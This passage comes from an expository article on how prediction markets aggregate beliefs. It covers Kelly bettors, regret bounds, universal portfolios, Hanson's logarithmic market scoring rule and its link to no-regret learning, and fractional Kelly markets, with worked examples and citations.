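With a repeated event such as a coin toss, the market could have a trader for every probability between 0 and 1. Each trader then has an infinitely small share of the wealth, so the regret bound ln(1/w_i) is infinite. But after T bets, traders whose beliefs are within about 1/√T of the best trader's are only a small constant behind it in log wealth. Together they started with about 1/√T of the money, so the market's regret is about ln √T, or ½ ln T, plus a constant.

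If the money is spread evenly over the beliefs, Orabona's upper bound on the regret after T bets is ln(T + 1). For 100 bets the bound is 4.62 nats, and the regret reaches it if the event happens every time or never. If the event happens 50 times, the regret is 2.08 nats. Regret is larger at the extremes because a trader who believes 0 or 1 has traders with similar beliefs on only one side.

Giving traders with extreme beliefs more money at the start solves this. Krichevsky and Trofimov, who were working on data compression, found a good way to do so in 1981. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes their forecaster as exponential weighting over all possible biases with η = 1, where the starting weight on belief p is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). In the market, these weights are the traders' shares of the starting money. If the event has happened k times in n bets,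 the next contract costs (k + ½)/(n + 1). After 10 successes in 15 bets, that is 0.656, compared with 0.647 if the money starts out evenly spread.

This forecaster's regret is at most about ½ ln(πT) for any sequence, and no forecaster can improve on that by more than a constant. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) reports that Krichevsky and Trofimov proved their method optimal for random data, and that Xie and Barron extended the result to individual sequences in 2000.

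The table below compares the bounds on regret. Each column uses its own loss and benchmark, so the relevant comparison is how fast the numbers grow.

| Rounds | 100 equal traders, log loss | A trader for every coin bias, log loss | 100 experts, losses between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.61 | 5.18 | 152 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.61 | 7.48 | 1,517 |

### Universal portfolios

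The prices in a market of Kelly bettors can't predict the whole sequence better than the best trader does. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the probability a Bayesian mixture gives to all the data is an average of the probabilities the experts gave, so it can't exceed the highest of them. They see this as a drawback because useful insights from the other experts go to waste.

Suppose trader A gives a probability of 0.9 to what happens in odd-numbered rounds and 0.1 to what happens in even-numbered rounds, while B does the reverse. Each has an average log loss of 1.20 per round. Someone who always used the midpoint of their forecasts would say 0.5 every time and have a loss of 0.69. The market does no better than A or B. If the traders start with equal wealth, A has 90% of the money after the first round. With most of the money behind A's bad forecast in the second round, the contract that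 pays out costs only 18 cents. After that round the traders have equal wealth again, and the cycle repeats.

Orseau, Lattimore and Legg note in *Soft-Bayes* (2019) that a Bayesian would expect this, because the mixture's hypotheses don't include fixed blends of the experts. One remedy is to add the blends as extra traders, as the information theorist Thomas Cover did for investments in 1991. He called the result a universal portfolio.

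Cover's traders are fund managers who each keep a fixed mix of stocks. Each day, a manager with a half-and-half mix sells some of whichever stock did better and buys the other, so that each is again half of the fund. Orabona gives an example with one stock whose price never changes and another that halves and doubles on alternate days. Buying and holding either stock earns nothing over each two-day cycle. The half-and-half manager's wealth is multiplied by 0.75 on one day and 1.5 on the next, a gain of 12.5% every two days, which more than doubles the money in 12 days. *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (2021) notes that the best manager always does at least as well as the best stock, because putting everything into one stock is also a fixed mix.

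An investor who follows Cover divides the money among managers, one for every possible mix of assets, and then leaves it alone. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) describes this as buying and holding the managers. The investor's wealth is the average of the managers' wealth, so successful managers come to control more of it. In practice, the investor can use a single account that holds the average of all the managers' portfolios, weighted by how much money each manager would have by now.

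If only one stock has any value at the end of each day, like the winner of a horse race, a manager who always puts 70% of their money in one stock behaves exactly like a Kelly bettor who believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Cover's portfolio is then equivalent to a market of Kelly bettors, with one for every belief.

Horse races are also the worst case. Orabona proves this by writing a manager's wealth after T days as a product of T sums, one for each day. Multiplying this out gives one term for every way of picking one stock per day. Each term is a number that depends only on stock prices, times the fractions that the manager held in the picked stocks. The product of those fractions is what the manager would have left after a series of races won by those stocks. So if the investor keeps at least a certain fraction of the manager's wealth in every possible series of races, the investor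 also keeps at least that fraction of the sum of all the terms, which is the manager's actual wealth.

The guarantee for two stocks is therefore the same as for a coin. With Krichevsky and Trofimov's starting weights, the investor ends up with at least 1/√(π(T + 1)) of the best manager's wealth, which is about one eighteenth over 100 days. In Orabona's example, the best manager turns a dollar into about 361 dollars in that time, so the investor has at least 20. Cover and Erik Ordentlich proved in 1996 that the fraction for three stocks is at least 1/(2T + 1), or 1/201 over 100 days. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) restates their result.

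The same method works for someone who bets repeatedly at fixed odds without knowing the true probability. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) shows that the best fixed mix in hindsight is set by the observed frequency of the event. Suppose a contract always costs 25 cents and pays out 40 times in 100 bets. The best fixed mix is then the Kelly bet from the first section, which turned 100 dollars into about 22,400. Someone who used Cover's method with no initial idea of the probability would still turn the same 100 dollars into at least 1,250.

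With many stocks, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Orabona's bound on the regret grows like (d − 1)/2 × ln T for d stocks. For 500 stocks over 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, the full bound is almost 1,200 nats. An investor could fall behind the best manager by 12% a day and still be within it. Averaging over all possible mixes also takes a lot of computation. Orseau and colleagues propose a method whose computation per round grows only in proportion to the number of experts, but its regret grows roughly with the square root of T. These results all ignore trading costs, which matter for managers who rebalance every day.

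### When no trader is right

If one trader always knows the true probabilities, the regret bound also limits how far the price can be from them. The price's relative entropy from the truth, added up over all bets, is at most ln(1/w_i) on average. If that trader started with 1% of the money, this limit is 4.61 nats. Each bet where the price is wrong by 10 percentage points or more adds at least 0.02 nats to the total, so the market can be that far off on at most about 230 bets on average, even if it runs forever.

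The bound holds even if no trader knows the true probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate price. In the earlier example where A says 0.8, B says 0.4 and the event happens 90% of the time, the price never falls more than 0.69 nats behind A. But A loses 0.037 nats per bet compared with someone who knows the true probability, so after 1,000 bets the price is about 37 nats behind that person. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* proves more generally that if a single Bayesian investor's hypotheses leave out the truth, the investor's regret against the best fixed rule in hindsight grows in proportion to the number of bets.

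More varied beliefs would help in this example. If 2,000 equally rich traders have beliefs spaced evenly between 0 and 1, one of them is almost exactly right. The limit on regret rises from 0.69 to 7.6 nats, but the better forecasts make up for that within about 200 bets. But even 2,000 fixed beliefs are not enough if the event's probability depends on something that no trader takes into account, such as the weather.

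## Do other kinds of prediction market learn in the same way?

A market of Kelly bettors learns because its price weights each trader's beliefs by wealth, and settled bets move wealth between traders. Either mechanism can change if traders have a different attitude to risk or if the exchange sets prices by formula.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

A Kelly bettor who becomes twice as rich doubles the size of the bet. A trader with constant absolute risk aversion makes the same bet at any level of wealth. The utility of such a trader is −exp(−ax), where x is wealth in dollars and a measures risk aversion. If the trader buys q contracts at price m, expected utility is proportional to

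−p exp(−aq(1 − m)) − (1 − p) exp(aqm)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = (1/a) [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(m/(1 − m))]

The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log odds of p, so demand is proportional to the gap between the trader's log odds and the price's. When purchases equal sales, the q_i add up to zero, and

ln(m/(1 − m)) = Σ v_i ln(p_i/(1 − p_i))

where v_i is 1/a_i divided by the sum of all the traders' 1/a_j. Taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for the event, doing the same for the probabilities against it, and rescaling the two results to add up to 1 gives the same price. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, derived it from trading, which gave the weights a meaning that they had often lacked. The least risk-averse traders count most.

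Suppose one trader gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. If they are equally rich Kelly bettors, the price is the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, 0.70. If they have the same constant absolute risk aversion, the price comes from the geometric mean of their odds. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the geometric mean is 3 to 1 and the price is 0.75.

Extreme beliefs have more influence on a geometric average than on an arithmetic one. If nine traders say 0.5 and a tenth says 0.0001, the arithmetic average is 0.45 but the geometric average is 0.28. If the tenth trader says 0, the geometric average is 0.

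In *Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey (2011) pointed out that both averages are standard ways to combine models in machine learning. The arithmetic average is a mixture of experts, and the geometric average is a product of experts. Storkey also considered traders who care only about average wealth and cannot borrow, so they stake everything they have. The market then clears when the buyers' share of the money equals the price, which agrees with Manski's example of the 33-cent contract. Storkey instead gives the price as the wealth-weighted median belief, which is right only at a price of 50 cents, because at lower prices buyers get more contracts for their money than sellers do.

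The next table compares the three kinds of trader over two bets on the same kind of event. The traders start with equal wealth and beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5.

| Traders | First price | Next price if the event happens | Next price if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Log utility | 0.70 | 0.757 | 0.567 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

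If traders stake everything they have, a single bet decides whose beliefs still affect the price. Traders with constant absolute risk aversion also win and lose money, but this doesn't change their later bets, and the losers can go ever deeper into debt. The price stays at 0.75 unless someone changes their mind. If the event happens 90% of the time, this price predicts worse than the better trader by about 0.07 nats per bet on average. After ten bets the expected gap is already larger than 0.69 nats, the furthest the Kelly market could ever fall behind that trader.

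Storkey studied traders with fixed beliefs and left learning to future work. But his markets can combine traders with different utilities and include specialists who know about only a few of the variables in a large problem. A specialist starts with the market's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that depends only on those variables. If traders have constant absolute risk aversion, the price of each full outcome is proportional to a product of the specialists' factors and one general trader's belief. Machine learning researchers call a model with this structure a factor graph.

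### Hanson's market maker

On an exchange with few traders, someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade, at prices set by a formula. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known one, the logarithmic market scoring rule or LMSR. A trader who moves the price of outcome s from m_s to m′_s receives

b ln(m′_s/m_s)

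if s occurs, where b is a constant chosen by the organiser. If the result is negative, the trader pays that amount. The rule therefore rewards traders for reducing the price's log loss. When we add up all the payments, the intermediate prices cancel, leaving only the first and last. If the market opens with equal prices for N outcomes, the organiser can lose at most b ln N, however many people trade.

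Traders don't have to report probabilities, because they can get the same payoffs by buying and selling contracts. If q_s is the number of contracts on outcome s that traders hold, the cost function and prices are

C(q) = b ln Σ_s exp(q_s/b)

m_s = exp(q_s/b) / Σ_r exp(q_r/b)

A trader pays the increase in C, and each price is the cost of a tiny extra purchase.

Suppose b is 100 dollars and a contract on an event opens at 50 cents. A trader who gives the event a probability of 0.9 and cares only about average profit keeps buying until the price reaches 90 cents, which takes about 220 contracts and costs 161 dollars. The trader gains 59 dollars if the event happens and loses 161 if it doesn't. If a second trader believes 0.5 and moves the price back to 50 cents, the second trader's gains and losses are the reverse of the first's, and the organiser breaks even. With a larger b, each trade moves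 the price less, but the organiser risks more money.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that this subsidy is worth paying only while traders are scarce. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book, where traders post their own prices. According to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), the major platforms, including Kalshi, now use order books.

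### When contracts are the experts

The LMSR price formula closely resembles the multiplicative-weights update from the last section. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, worked out the connection. They treat the contract on each outcome as an expert and its price as that expert's weight. Whenever expert s has a loss of ℓ_s, the algorithm simulates selling εℓ_s contracts on outcome s to the market maker, where ε is a small number. Selling lowers the price, so experts with large losses lose weight. Once the experts' total losses have reached L_s, the LMSR prices are

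m_s = exp(−εL_s/b) / Σ_r exp(−εL_r/b)

These are the multiplicative weights for equal starting weights and a learning rate of η = ε/b.

The limit on the organiser's losses then becomes a limit on regret. If outcome s occurs, the organiser owes the traders q_s, which here is −εL_s. The organiser has also paid about ε times the learner's total loss for the contracts, because each sale took place at prices equal to the learner's weights. The organiser's overall loss is therefore about ε times the learner's regret to expert s, and it cannot exceed b ln N. Chen and Vaughan add a correction for price movements during each sale and obtain

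regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT

With the best choice of η, this limit is 2√(T ln N), which does not depend on the market's constant b. For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds it is 429. That is weaker than the limit of 152 in the last section, but both limits grow at the same rate.

The argument extends to every market maker with a convex cost function and prices that don't change too quickly. Chen and Vaughan proved that the weights then minimise

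Σ m_s L_s + R(m)/ε

where R is a convex penalty that depends on the cost function. Learning theorists call this method "follow the regularised leader". Without the penalty, all the weight would go to the expert with the lowest loss so far, a predictable choice that an adversary could exploit. For the LMSR, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. A version of Hanson's rule based on squared error leads to another standard algorithm, online gradient descent.

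A market maker and a Kelly market can therefore use the same formula while learning about different things.

| | Kelly market | Automated market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Traders | Contracts on the outcomes |
| Weights | Wealth shares | Prices |
| Losses | Log losses of the traders' forecasts | Contracts sold to the market maker |
| When weights change | When an event is settled | After each trade, before the event is settled |

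Chen and Vaughan suggest that their result helps to explain why prediction markets are accurate, but their regret bound takes the orders as data and holds whether or not those orders are sensible. If misinformed traders keep buying, the price rises with their purchases, even though the organiser's loss stays within its limit. A Kelly market's regret bound, by contrast, compares forecasts with what happened.

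### Kelly bettors who trade one at a time

Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Interpreting prediction markets*, studied Kelly bettors who trade with a market maker. The traders arrive one at a time, with beliefs and wealth drawn independently from fixed distributions. A trader with wealth W and belief p buys W(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts at price m, the Kelly amount from the earlier derivation, and the market maker then changes the price. Under the LMSR, the price's log odds rise by the number of contracts divided by b.

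They proved that this process is an example of stochastic mirror descent. Gradient descent minimises a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The stochastic version estimates the slope from random data, and mirror descent measures the steps on a transformed scale, which for the LMSR is log odds. The function that the price descends is

W̄ D(p̄‖m)

where W̄ is the traders' average wealth and p̄ is their average belief. Its slope is W̄(m − p̄)/(m(1 − m)). The average Kelly purchase is this slope with the sign reversed, so trading pushes the price towards p̄. The learning rate is 1/b.

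The proof assumes that each trader buys everything at the old price, but a real LMSR raises the price during the purchase. The difference is large when b is small. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader with 20 dollars believes the probability is 0.9. At the old price, the trader would buy 32 contracts, which would move the price to 0.58 if b is 100, but to 0.96 if b is 10, which is higher than the trader's own belief.

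Even after many trades, the latest price can be a poor guide to what traders believe. In one simulation by Frongillo and colleagues, each trader saw six tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and the traders' average belief was about 0.59. Over 2,000 trades the price kept jumping well away from this average, while the running average of past prices stayed close to it. In other simulations, which used beliefs from a survey about US state elections, averaging past prices helped most when opinions varied widely and b was small. When people largely agreed, the latest price did better. Their analysis suggests increasing b in proportion to the square root of the number of trades, so that later traders move the price less.

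A bookmaker who wants to make money will not use such a rule. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, showed that if the prices of the two sides add up to 1, a bookmaker facing Kelly bettors expects a profit only when the price lies strictly between the bookmaker's own belief and the bettors' average belief. The bookmaker therefore expects no profit from a price that reveals the bettors' average belief by matching it. If the bookmaker can also charge a margin, the price may reveal even less. For example, if bettors' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the bookmaker's own belief is 0.5, the most profitable price is 71 cents for each side.

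### When the final price reflects the crowd

When traders care only about average profit, each one moves an LMSR price all the way to their own belief, so the final price is the last trader's belief rather than an average. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) examines a case where the price does average traders' information. If each trader has an equally large private sample of data and combines it with the current price in a Bayesian way, the final price is a simple average of the samples and the opening price. To give the current price the right weight, traders need to know how many others have already traded, so the paper recommends publishing that number.

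The other way is risk aversion. A trader with constant absolute risk aversion a moves the price's log odds only a fraction 1/(1 + ab) of the way to the log odds of their own belief. If b is 100, a is 0.01 and the market opens at 0.5, a trader with a belief of 0.9 stops trading when the price reaches 0.75. This equals the geometric average of 0.9 and 0.5 above, because the market maker acts like a second trader with a belief of 0.5.

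Abernethy and colleagues proved such results for more than yes-or-no events. In their markets, one contract can pay an amount that depends on a number, such as next month's rainfall, and another can pay the square of that number. Their prices give a mean and a variance. The market maker's prices thus describe a probability distribution from an exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution. The numbers of contracts outstanding are the distribution's natural parameters, which for a yes-or-no event are equivalent to the log odds. When all traders have constant absolute risk aversion, the equilibrium parameters are a weighted average of the opening parameters and those of the traders' beliefs, with more weight on traders who tolerate more risk.

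The opening price therefore always affects the final price. If ten traders with a = 0.01 all believe 0.9 and b is 100, the final price is 0.88. If b is 1,000, the market maker has as much weight as all ten traders combined, and the final price is 0.75.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) proved in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that trading reaches a final price if traders are risk-averse, keep their beliefs fixed and keep coming back to trade, given some technical conditions on their utilities. At that point, no trader could gain expected utility without another losing some or the market maker falling below its starting utility, so the allocation is efficient by the traders' own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. With constant absolute risk aversion, the order in which people trade doesn't affect the final price.

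With log utility, the order in which people trade can affect the final price, because early trades change how much wealth people have in each outcome. The same is true of other utilities with constant relative risk aversion. In one example with two traders and three possible outcomes, the final price of the first outcome was 0.445 or 0.480, depending on who traded first. Yu and colleagues proved that such differences fade as the number of traders grows, if the traders' beliefs and wealth are independent draws from the same distribution and they trade in random order. If everyone has log utility, including the market maker, the final price is roughly the wealth-weighted average belief. The market maker's opening price counts as one more belief, and its weight falls as the final price moves further from it.

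In simulations, *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) found that a new type of market maker's prices still converged to the traders' belief when the traders had limited budgets, but smaller budgets slowed convergence.

### Budgets that carry over between markets

A market maker can also learn which traders to trust if the traders keep their winnings for the next event. Abernethy and colleagues considered traders whose budgets limit how far they can move the price. With b = 1, a trader's money changes by the amount their trade reduced the price's log loss, so a trader who starts with 5 dollars can add at most 5 nats to the price's total log loss before going broke.

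Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, used budgets of this kind to combine reports from honest participants and attackers. Participants report one after another, so an attacker can see and copy earlier reports. Copying doesn't increase the attacker's budget, because a budget grows only when its owner changes the forecast for the better. The algorithm's regret stays bounded even relative to a forecaster who knows from the start which participants are honest.

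Such budgets reward accuracy, but they are not posterior weights. Suppose a trader improves the price by 0.1 nats in each of 100 markets. With b = 1 and no special rule for sizing bets, the trader gains 10 dollars. A Kelly bettor whose forecasts beat the price by the same amount in each of 100 bets multiplies their money by about 22,000.

### Why Bayes' rule requires log utility

Among price takers who maximise the expected utility of their wealth after each bet, only those with log utility have wealth that follows Bayes' rule at all beliefs and prices. To see why, let U be the trader's utility and x_s their wealth if outcome s occurs. At the best bet, a dollar spent on any outcome's contract must add the same expected utility, so

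p_s U′(x_s)/m_s

is the same for every s. Bayes' rule requires x_s = w p_s/m_s, where w is the trader's wealth before the bet. Substituting this shows that x_s U′(x_s) must also be the same for every s. Since beliefs and prices can take any values, xU′(x) has to be constant, and the only utility with this property is the logarithm, apart from its scale and starting point.

Because wealth moves in this way, the price also responds correctly to news that the traders have bet on. For example, the two Kelly bettors have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, and the price is 0.70. Both think a poll result has an 80% chance if the event will happen and a 40% chance if it won't. The first trader therefore gives the poll result a probability of 0.76, and the second 0.60. If they bet on the poll and the result comes in, the first trader's wealth share rises to 0.56. Their beliefs about the event rise to 0.947 and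 0.667, and the new price is 0.824. A single Bayesian who started at 0.70 would reach the same number. If the exchange had offered no contract on the poll, the two traders would still be equally rich and the price would be only 0.807.

A geometric average with fixed weights also updates correctly here, from 0.75 to 0.857, without any bet on the poll. This works only because both traders agree on how likely the poll result is under each outcome. The Kelly market doesn't need that agreement, because the bet on the poll moves money to whoever predicted it better.

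## How does a market learn when traders stake only part of the Kelly bet?

A fractional Kelly bettor stakes a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Gamblers usually do this to reduce risk or to allow for errors in their probabilities. In the first section's example, a contract costs 25 cents and the bettor thinks the event is 40% likely. With λ = ½, the bettor stakes 10% of wealth instead of 20% and gives up only about a quarter of the expected log growth. If the event's true probability is 30%, the full Kelly bettor loses about 1.5% of wealth per bet in the long run, but the half Kelly bettor gains about 0.5%.

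### Smaller bets and weaker beliefs

Beygelzimer and colleagues found another way to read the smaller bet. If p is above the price m, the stake as a fraction of wealth is

λ(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

The two sides are equal because p′ − m = λ(p − m), and the same substitution works for bets against the event. A fractional Kelly bettor with belief p therefore bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor with belief p′, which lies between p and the price. In the example, the half Kelly bettor bets like a full Kelly bettor who thinks the event is 32.5% likely.

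The bet is also the one that a full Kelly bettor with belief p would make with only λ times as much money. The earlier pricing formula therefore still holds if we multiply each trader's wealth by λ:

m = Σ λ_i w_i p_i / Σ λ_j w_j

If everyone has the same λ, it cancels and the price is again the wealth-weighted average belief. Otherwise, traders with a higher λ have more influence on the price relative to their wealth, whether or not they forecast better. In the earlier example, traders A and B have equal wealth and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4. If A bets full Kelly and B bets half Kelly, the price is 0.667 instead of 0.6.

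When the bet settles, trader i's wealth becomes

if the event happens: w_i (1 − λ_i + λ_i p_i/m)

if it does not: w_i (1 − λ_i + λ_i (1 − p_i)/(1 − m))

The trader in effect keeps a fraction 1 − λ_i of wealth in cash and bets the full Kelly amount with the rest. If all traders have the same λ, each settled bet moves the wealth shares a fraction λ of the way from their old values to the Bayesian posterior. The next table shows this for A and B, who start with 60 dollars each and trade at a price of 0.6.

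| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| A's stake on the event | $30 | $15 |
| B's stake against it | $20 | $10 |
| Shares of A and B if the event happens | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.583 and 0.417 |
| Next price if the event happens | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Shares of A and B if it does not | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| Next price if it does not | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Under full Kelly betting, the order of outcomes makes no difference. After one event that happens and one that doesn't, A has 40% of the money either way. With half Kelly bets, A has 45.1% if the event that happened came first and 46.0% if it came second. The latest outcome counts slightly more because the traders rebalance between bets. A winner moves part of the gain into cash, and a loser takes money out of cash to bet again.

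### The same rule in online learning

Orseau and colleagues arrived at this update without thinking about markets. Their method, Soft-Bayes, forecasts with a weighted mixture M of the experts' probabilities and then changes each weight to

w_i (1 − η + η p_i/M)

where p_i and M are the probabilities that expert i and the mixture gave to what happened. If all traders have the same λ, this is the fractional Kelly update with M as the price and η as λ. The researchers started from an older algorithm called Prod, which multiplies each expert's weight by 1 minus a multiple of the expert's loss. They replaced the log loss with a straight-line approximation, and rescaling the weights then gave the formula above.

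They describe Soft-Bayes as a slowed-down Bayes' rule, and also as ordinary Bayes' rule applied to "sleepy" experts. A sleepy expert predicts partly from its own model and partly by repeating the mixture's prediction, which gives the same p′ as before. So wealth in a fractional Kelly market follows Bayes' rule exactly, but the hypotheses are the revised beliefs p′_i, which change whenever the price does.

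An expert that gives zero probability to the actual outcome loses only a fraction η of its weight. Ordinary Bayes would reduce that weight to zero, and so would a tempered posterior, the other common way to slow Bayes down. No expert's weight can rise by more than η in one round.

The slower update also weakens the guarantee from the section on regret. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so each bet changes a fractional bettor's log wealth by at least λ times the price's log loss minus the bettor's own. Since no trader can own more than all the money, the market's total log loss L and trader i's total log loss L_i satisfy

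L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)/λ

With 100 equally rich traders and λ = 0.2, regret is at most 23 nats, compared with at most 4.61 for full Kelly bettors. If the only aim is to keep up with the best single trader, λ = 1 gives the best guarantee.

A market can do much better against a fixed blend of its traders when they make small stakes. In the earlier example where two traders took turns being right, a market of full Kelly bettors lost 1.20 nats per round, while always forecasting the midpoint lost 0.69, a gap of about 5,100 nats over 10,000 rounds. Orseau and colleagues proved that, with a suitable η, Soft-Bayes never falls more than 2√(TN ln N) + ln N behind the best fixed blend of N experts over T rounds. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 236 nats. It requires an η of about 0.006, so the traders would have to stake less than a hundredth of the Kelly amount.

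### A market that discounts the past

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 traders with fixed beliefs, this time with λ = 0.2. Over 150 bets, the frequency of the event settled but the price kept moving. The price closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each outcome counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so an outcome from 17 bets ago has half the weight of the latest. The researchers chose 0.96 by hand to fit the curve.

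Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Wealth and Price Distribution by Diffusive Approximation in a Repeated Prediction Market*, give a formula for the price change in a market of two traders, which helps to explain the discounting. The same algebra works for any number of traders with equal λ. If V is the variance of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, the price

rises by λV/m if the event happens

falls by λV/(1 − m) if it does not

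When full Kelly bettors start with evenly spread beliefs, V shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of bets, so each new outcome moves the price less. With smaller stakes, V shrinks much more slowly. Suppose the price and the true probability are both 0.5, and a trader believes the probability is 0.8. A full Kelly bettor loses an average of 0.22 nats per bet and typically has almost nothing left after 150 bets. A trader who stakes a fifth of the Kelly bet (λ = 0.2) loses only 0.007 nats per bet and typically still has about a third of their starting wealth. When the price is right, the average loss from a wrong belief is roughly proportional to λ².

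With a discount of 0.96, a discounted frequency near 0.5 moves by 0.02 after each outcome. For the price to move that much when λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the beliefs must be about 0.22, not far below the 0.29 of evenly spread beliefs. The discount of 0.96 is therefore specific to this run of 150 bets, and it would move closer to 1 as wealth became more concentrated.

In the simulation, the event happened 69 times in 150 bets. The traders' wealth was spread much more widely over their beliefs than the matching Beta(70, 82) posterior. A Beta distribution based on fewer observations did not fit precisely either. Discounting old outcomes is a disadvantage here because the true probability never changes. Fixed share, an update covered in a later section, deals directly with a changing probability.

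### How much to trust the price

Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret λ as a trader's confidence relative to the market. Suppose a trader has seen t tosses of a coin and thinks the price reflects t′ other tosses. Pooling the two samples gives the revised belief p′ with

λ = t/(t + t′)

A trader who has seen 10 tosses and assumes the market price reflects 40 should use λ = 0.2. If the trader's own estimate is 0.6 and the price is 0.5, the revised belief is 0.52. The formula assumes that the samples don't overlap, so it gives the price too much weight if the other traders are betting on the same data.

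The no-trade theorems imply that fully rational traders should set λ to zero. Beygelzimer and colleagues reply that people do disagree and trade, but think that giving the price a lot of weight is often wise. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

Traders can't all defer completely to the market price, because someone has to put an opinion into the price before others can learn from it. If every λ is zero, the pricing formula becomes zero divided by zero. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) excludes this case from its model because it leaves the equilibrium indeterminate.

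A trader can also learn λ from experience by treating their own forecasts and the market's as two experts. Suppose A keeps 30 dollars in cash and bets the full Kelly amount with another 30, without moving money between the two accounts. The cash account follows the market's forecast, because a trader who agrees with the price places no bet. λ is the betting account's share of A's money. If the event happens, the betting account grows to 40 dollars and λ rises to 40/70, or 0.571. If it does not, the account falls to 15 dollars and λ drops to 15/45, or 0.333. Bayes' rule gives A's belief the same posterior weights when A's belief and the price each start with a weight of one half.

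Trader A sets aside half the starting money and makes full Kelly bets with the rest, never moving money between the two accounts. A can never lose more than half the starting money, and always has at least half of what full Kelly betting with the same beliefs would have produced. If every trader did this, the betting accounts would follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the price would be the same as in a full Kelly market with half as much money. The discounting of old outcomes and the slow spread of wealth occur because traders rebalance to keep λ, the fraction of the Kelly bet they stake, fixed.

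### How small stakes keep rival beliefs alive

In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) studied the long-run behavior of a fractional Kelly market where traders have fixed beliefs and bet on independent events that all have the same true probability, r. If two traders both overestimate r or both underestimate it, the one closer to r eventually gets all the money, whatever λ they share, just as in a full Kelly market.

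Staking less changes the outcome when the true probability lies between the traders' beliefs. The researchers simulated two traders with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 and a true probability r of 0.6. When both made full Kelly bets, the trader who believed 0.8 ended up with all the money and the price went to 0.8. When both staked only 1% of the Kelly bet (λ = 0.01), both kept money and the price averaged about 0.6. Results were similar for traders with constant relative risk aversion γ, who have log utility at γ = 1 and bet less as γ rises. At γ = 20, the market behaved almost exactly like one with λ = 0.01.

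Both traders can survive because each does better when the other is rich. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the trader who believes 0.8 has almost all the money, so the price is close to 0.8. The poorer trader acts on a revised belief of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7. That is closer to the truth than 0.8, so the poorer trader gains on the richer one by about 0.08 nats per bet, and the price falls until the advantage passes back to the trader who believes 0.8. With these beliefs, both traders survive if λ is below about 0.85. Above that, the poorer trader's revised belief is so low that it is a worse forecast than 0.8.

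Kets and colleagues conjectured that the average price approaches the true probability as λ approaches zero. Dindo and Massari later proved a related result for economies with many traders, some of whom mix their own beliefs with the market's. If some of these mixing traders err in each direction and they all rely almost entirely on the market, its forecast becomes almost exactly right.

### Does the price reach the true probability?

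Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, studied the same model as Kets and colleagues, with fixed beliefs, a constant true probability and the same λ for everyone. They proved that if two traders both survive, the price never settles but keeps moving between their beliefs, repeatedly coming close to each. Even its long-run average generally differs from the true probability, so averaging more prices doesn't remove the error. The average is usually too close to the belief with the lower relative entropy from the truth, because the trader who holds that belief has more of the money.

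In one of their examples, the event has a probability of 0.2, one trader believes it is 0.1, the other believes it is 0.32, and λ is 0.96. The average price is 0.319, which is further from 0.2 than the first trader's belief. But measured by relative entropy, the average price is off by 0.0355, compared with 0.0444 for the first trader's belief and 0.0360 for the second's. They proved that when two traders survive, the average price is always closer to the true probability on this measure than either trader's belief.

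This follows from the inequality behind the regret bound. A trader's log wealth grows by at least λ times the amount by which the price's log loss exceeds the trader's own, and by strictly more whenever the trader's belief differs from the price. A trader who survives alongside a rival has no long-run growth in log wealth, so the price must have a lower average log loss than that trader. Averaging the prices reduces the loss further.

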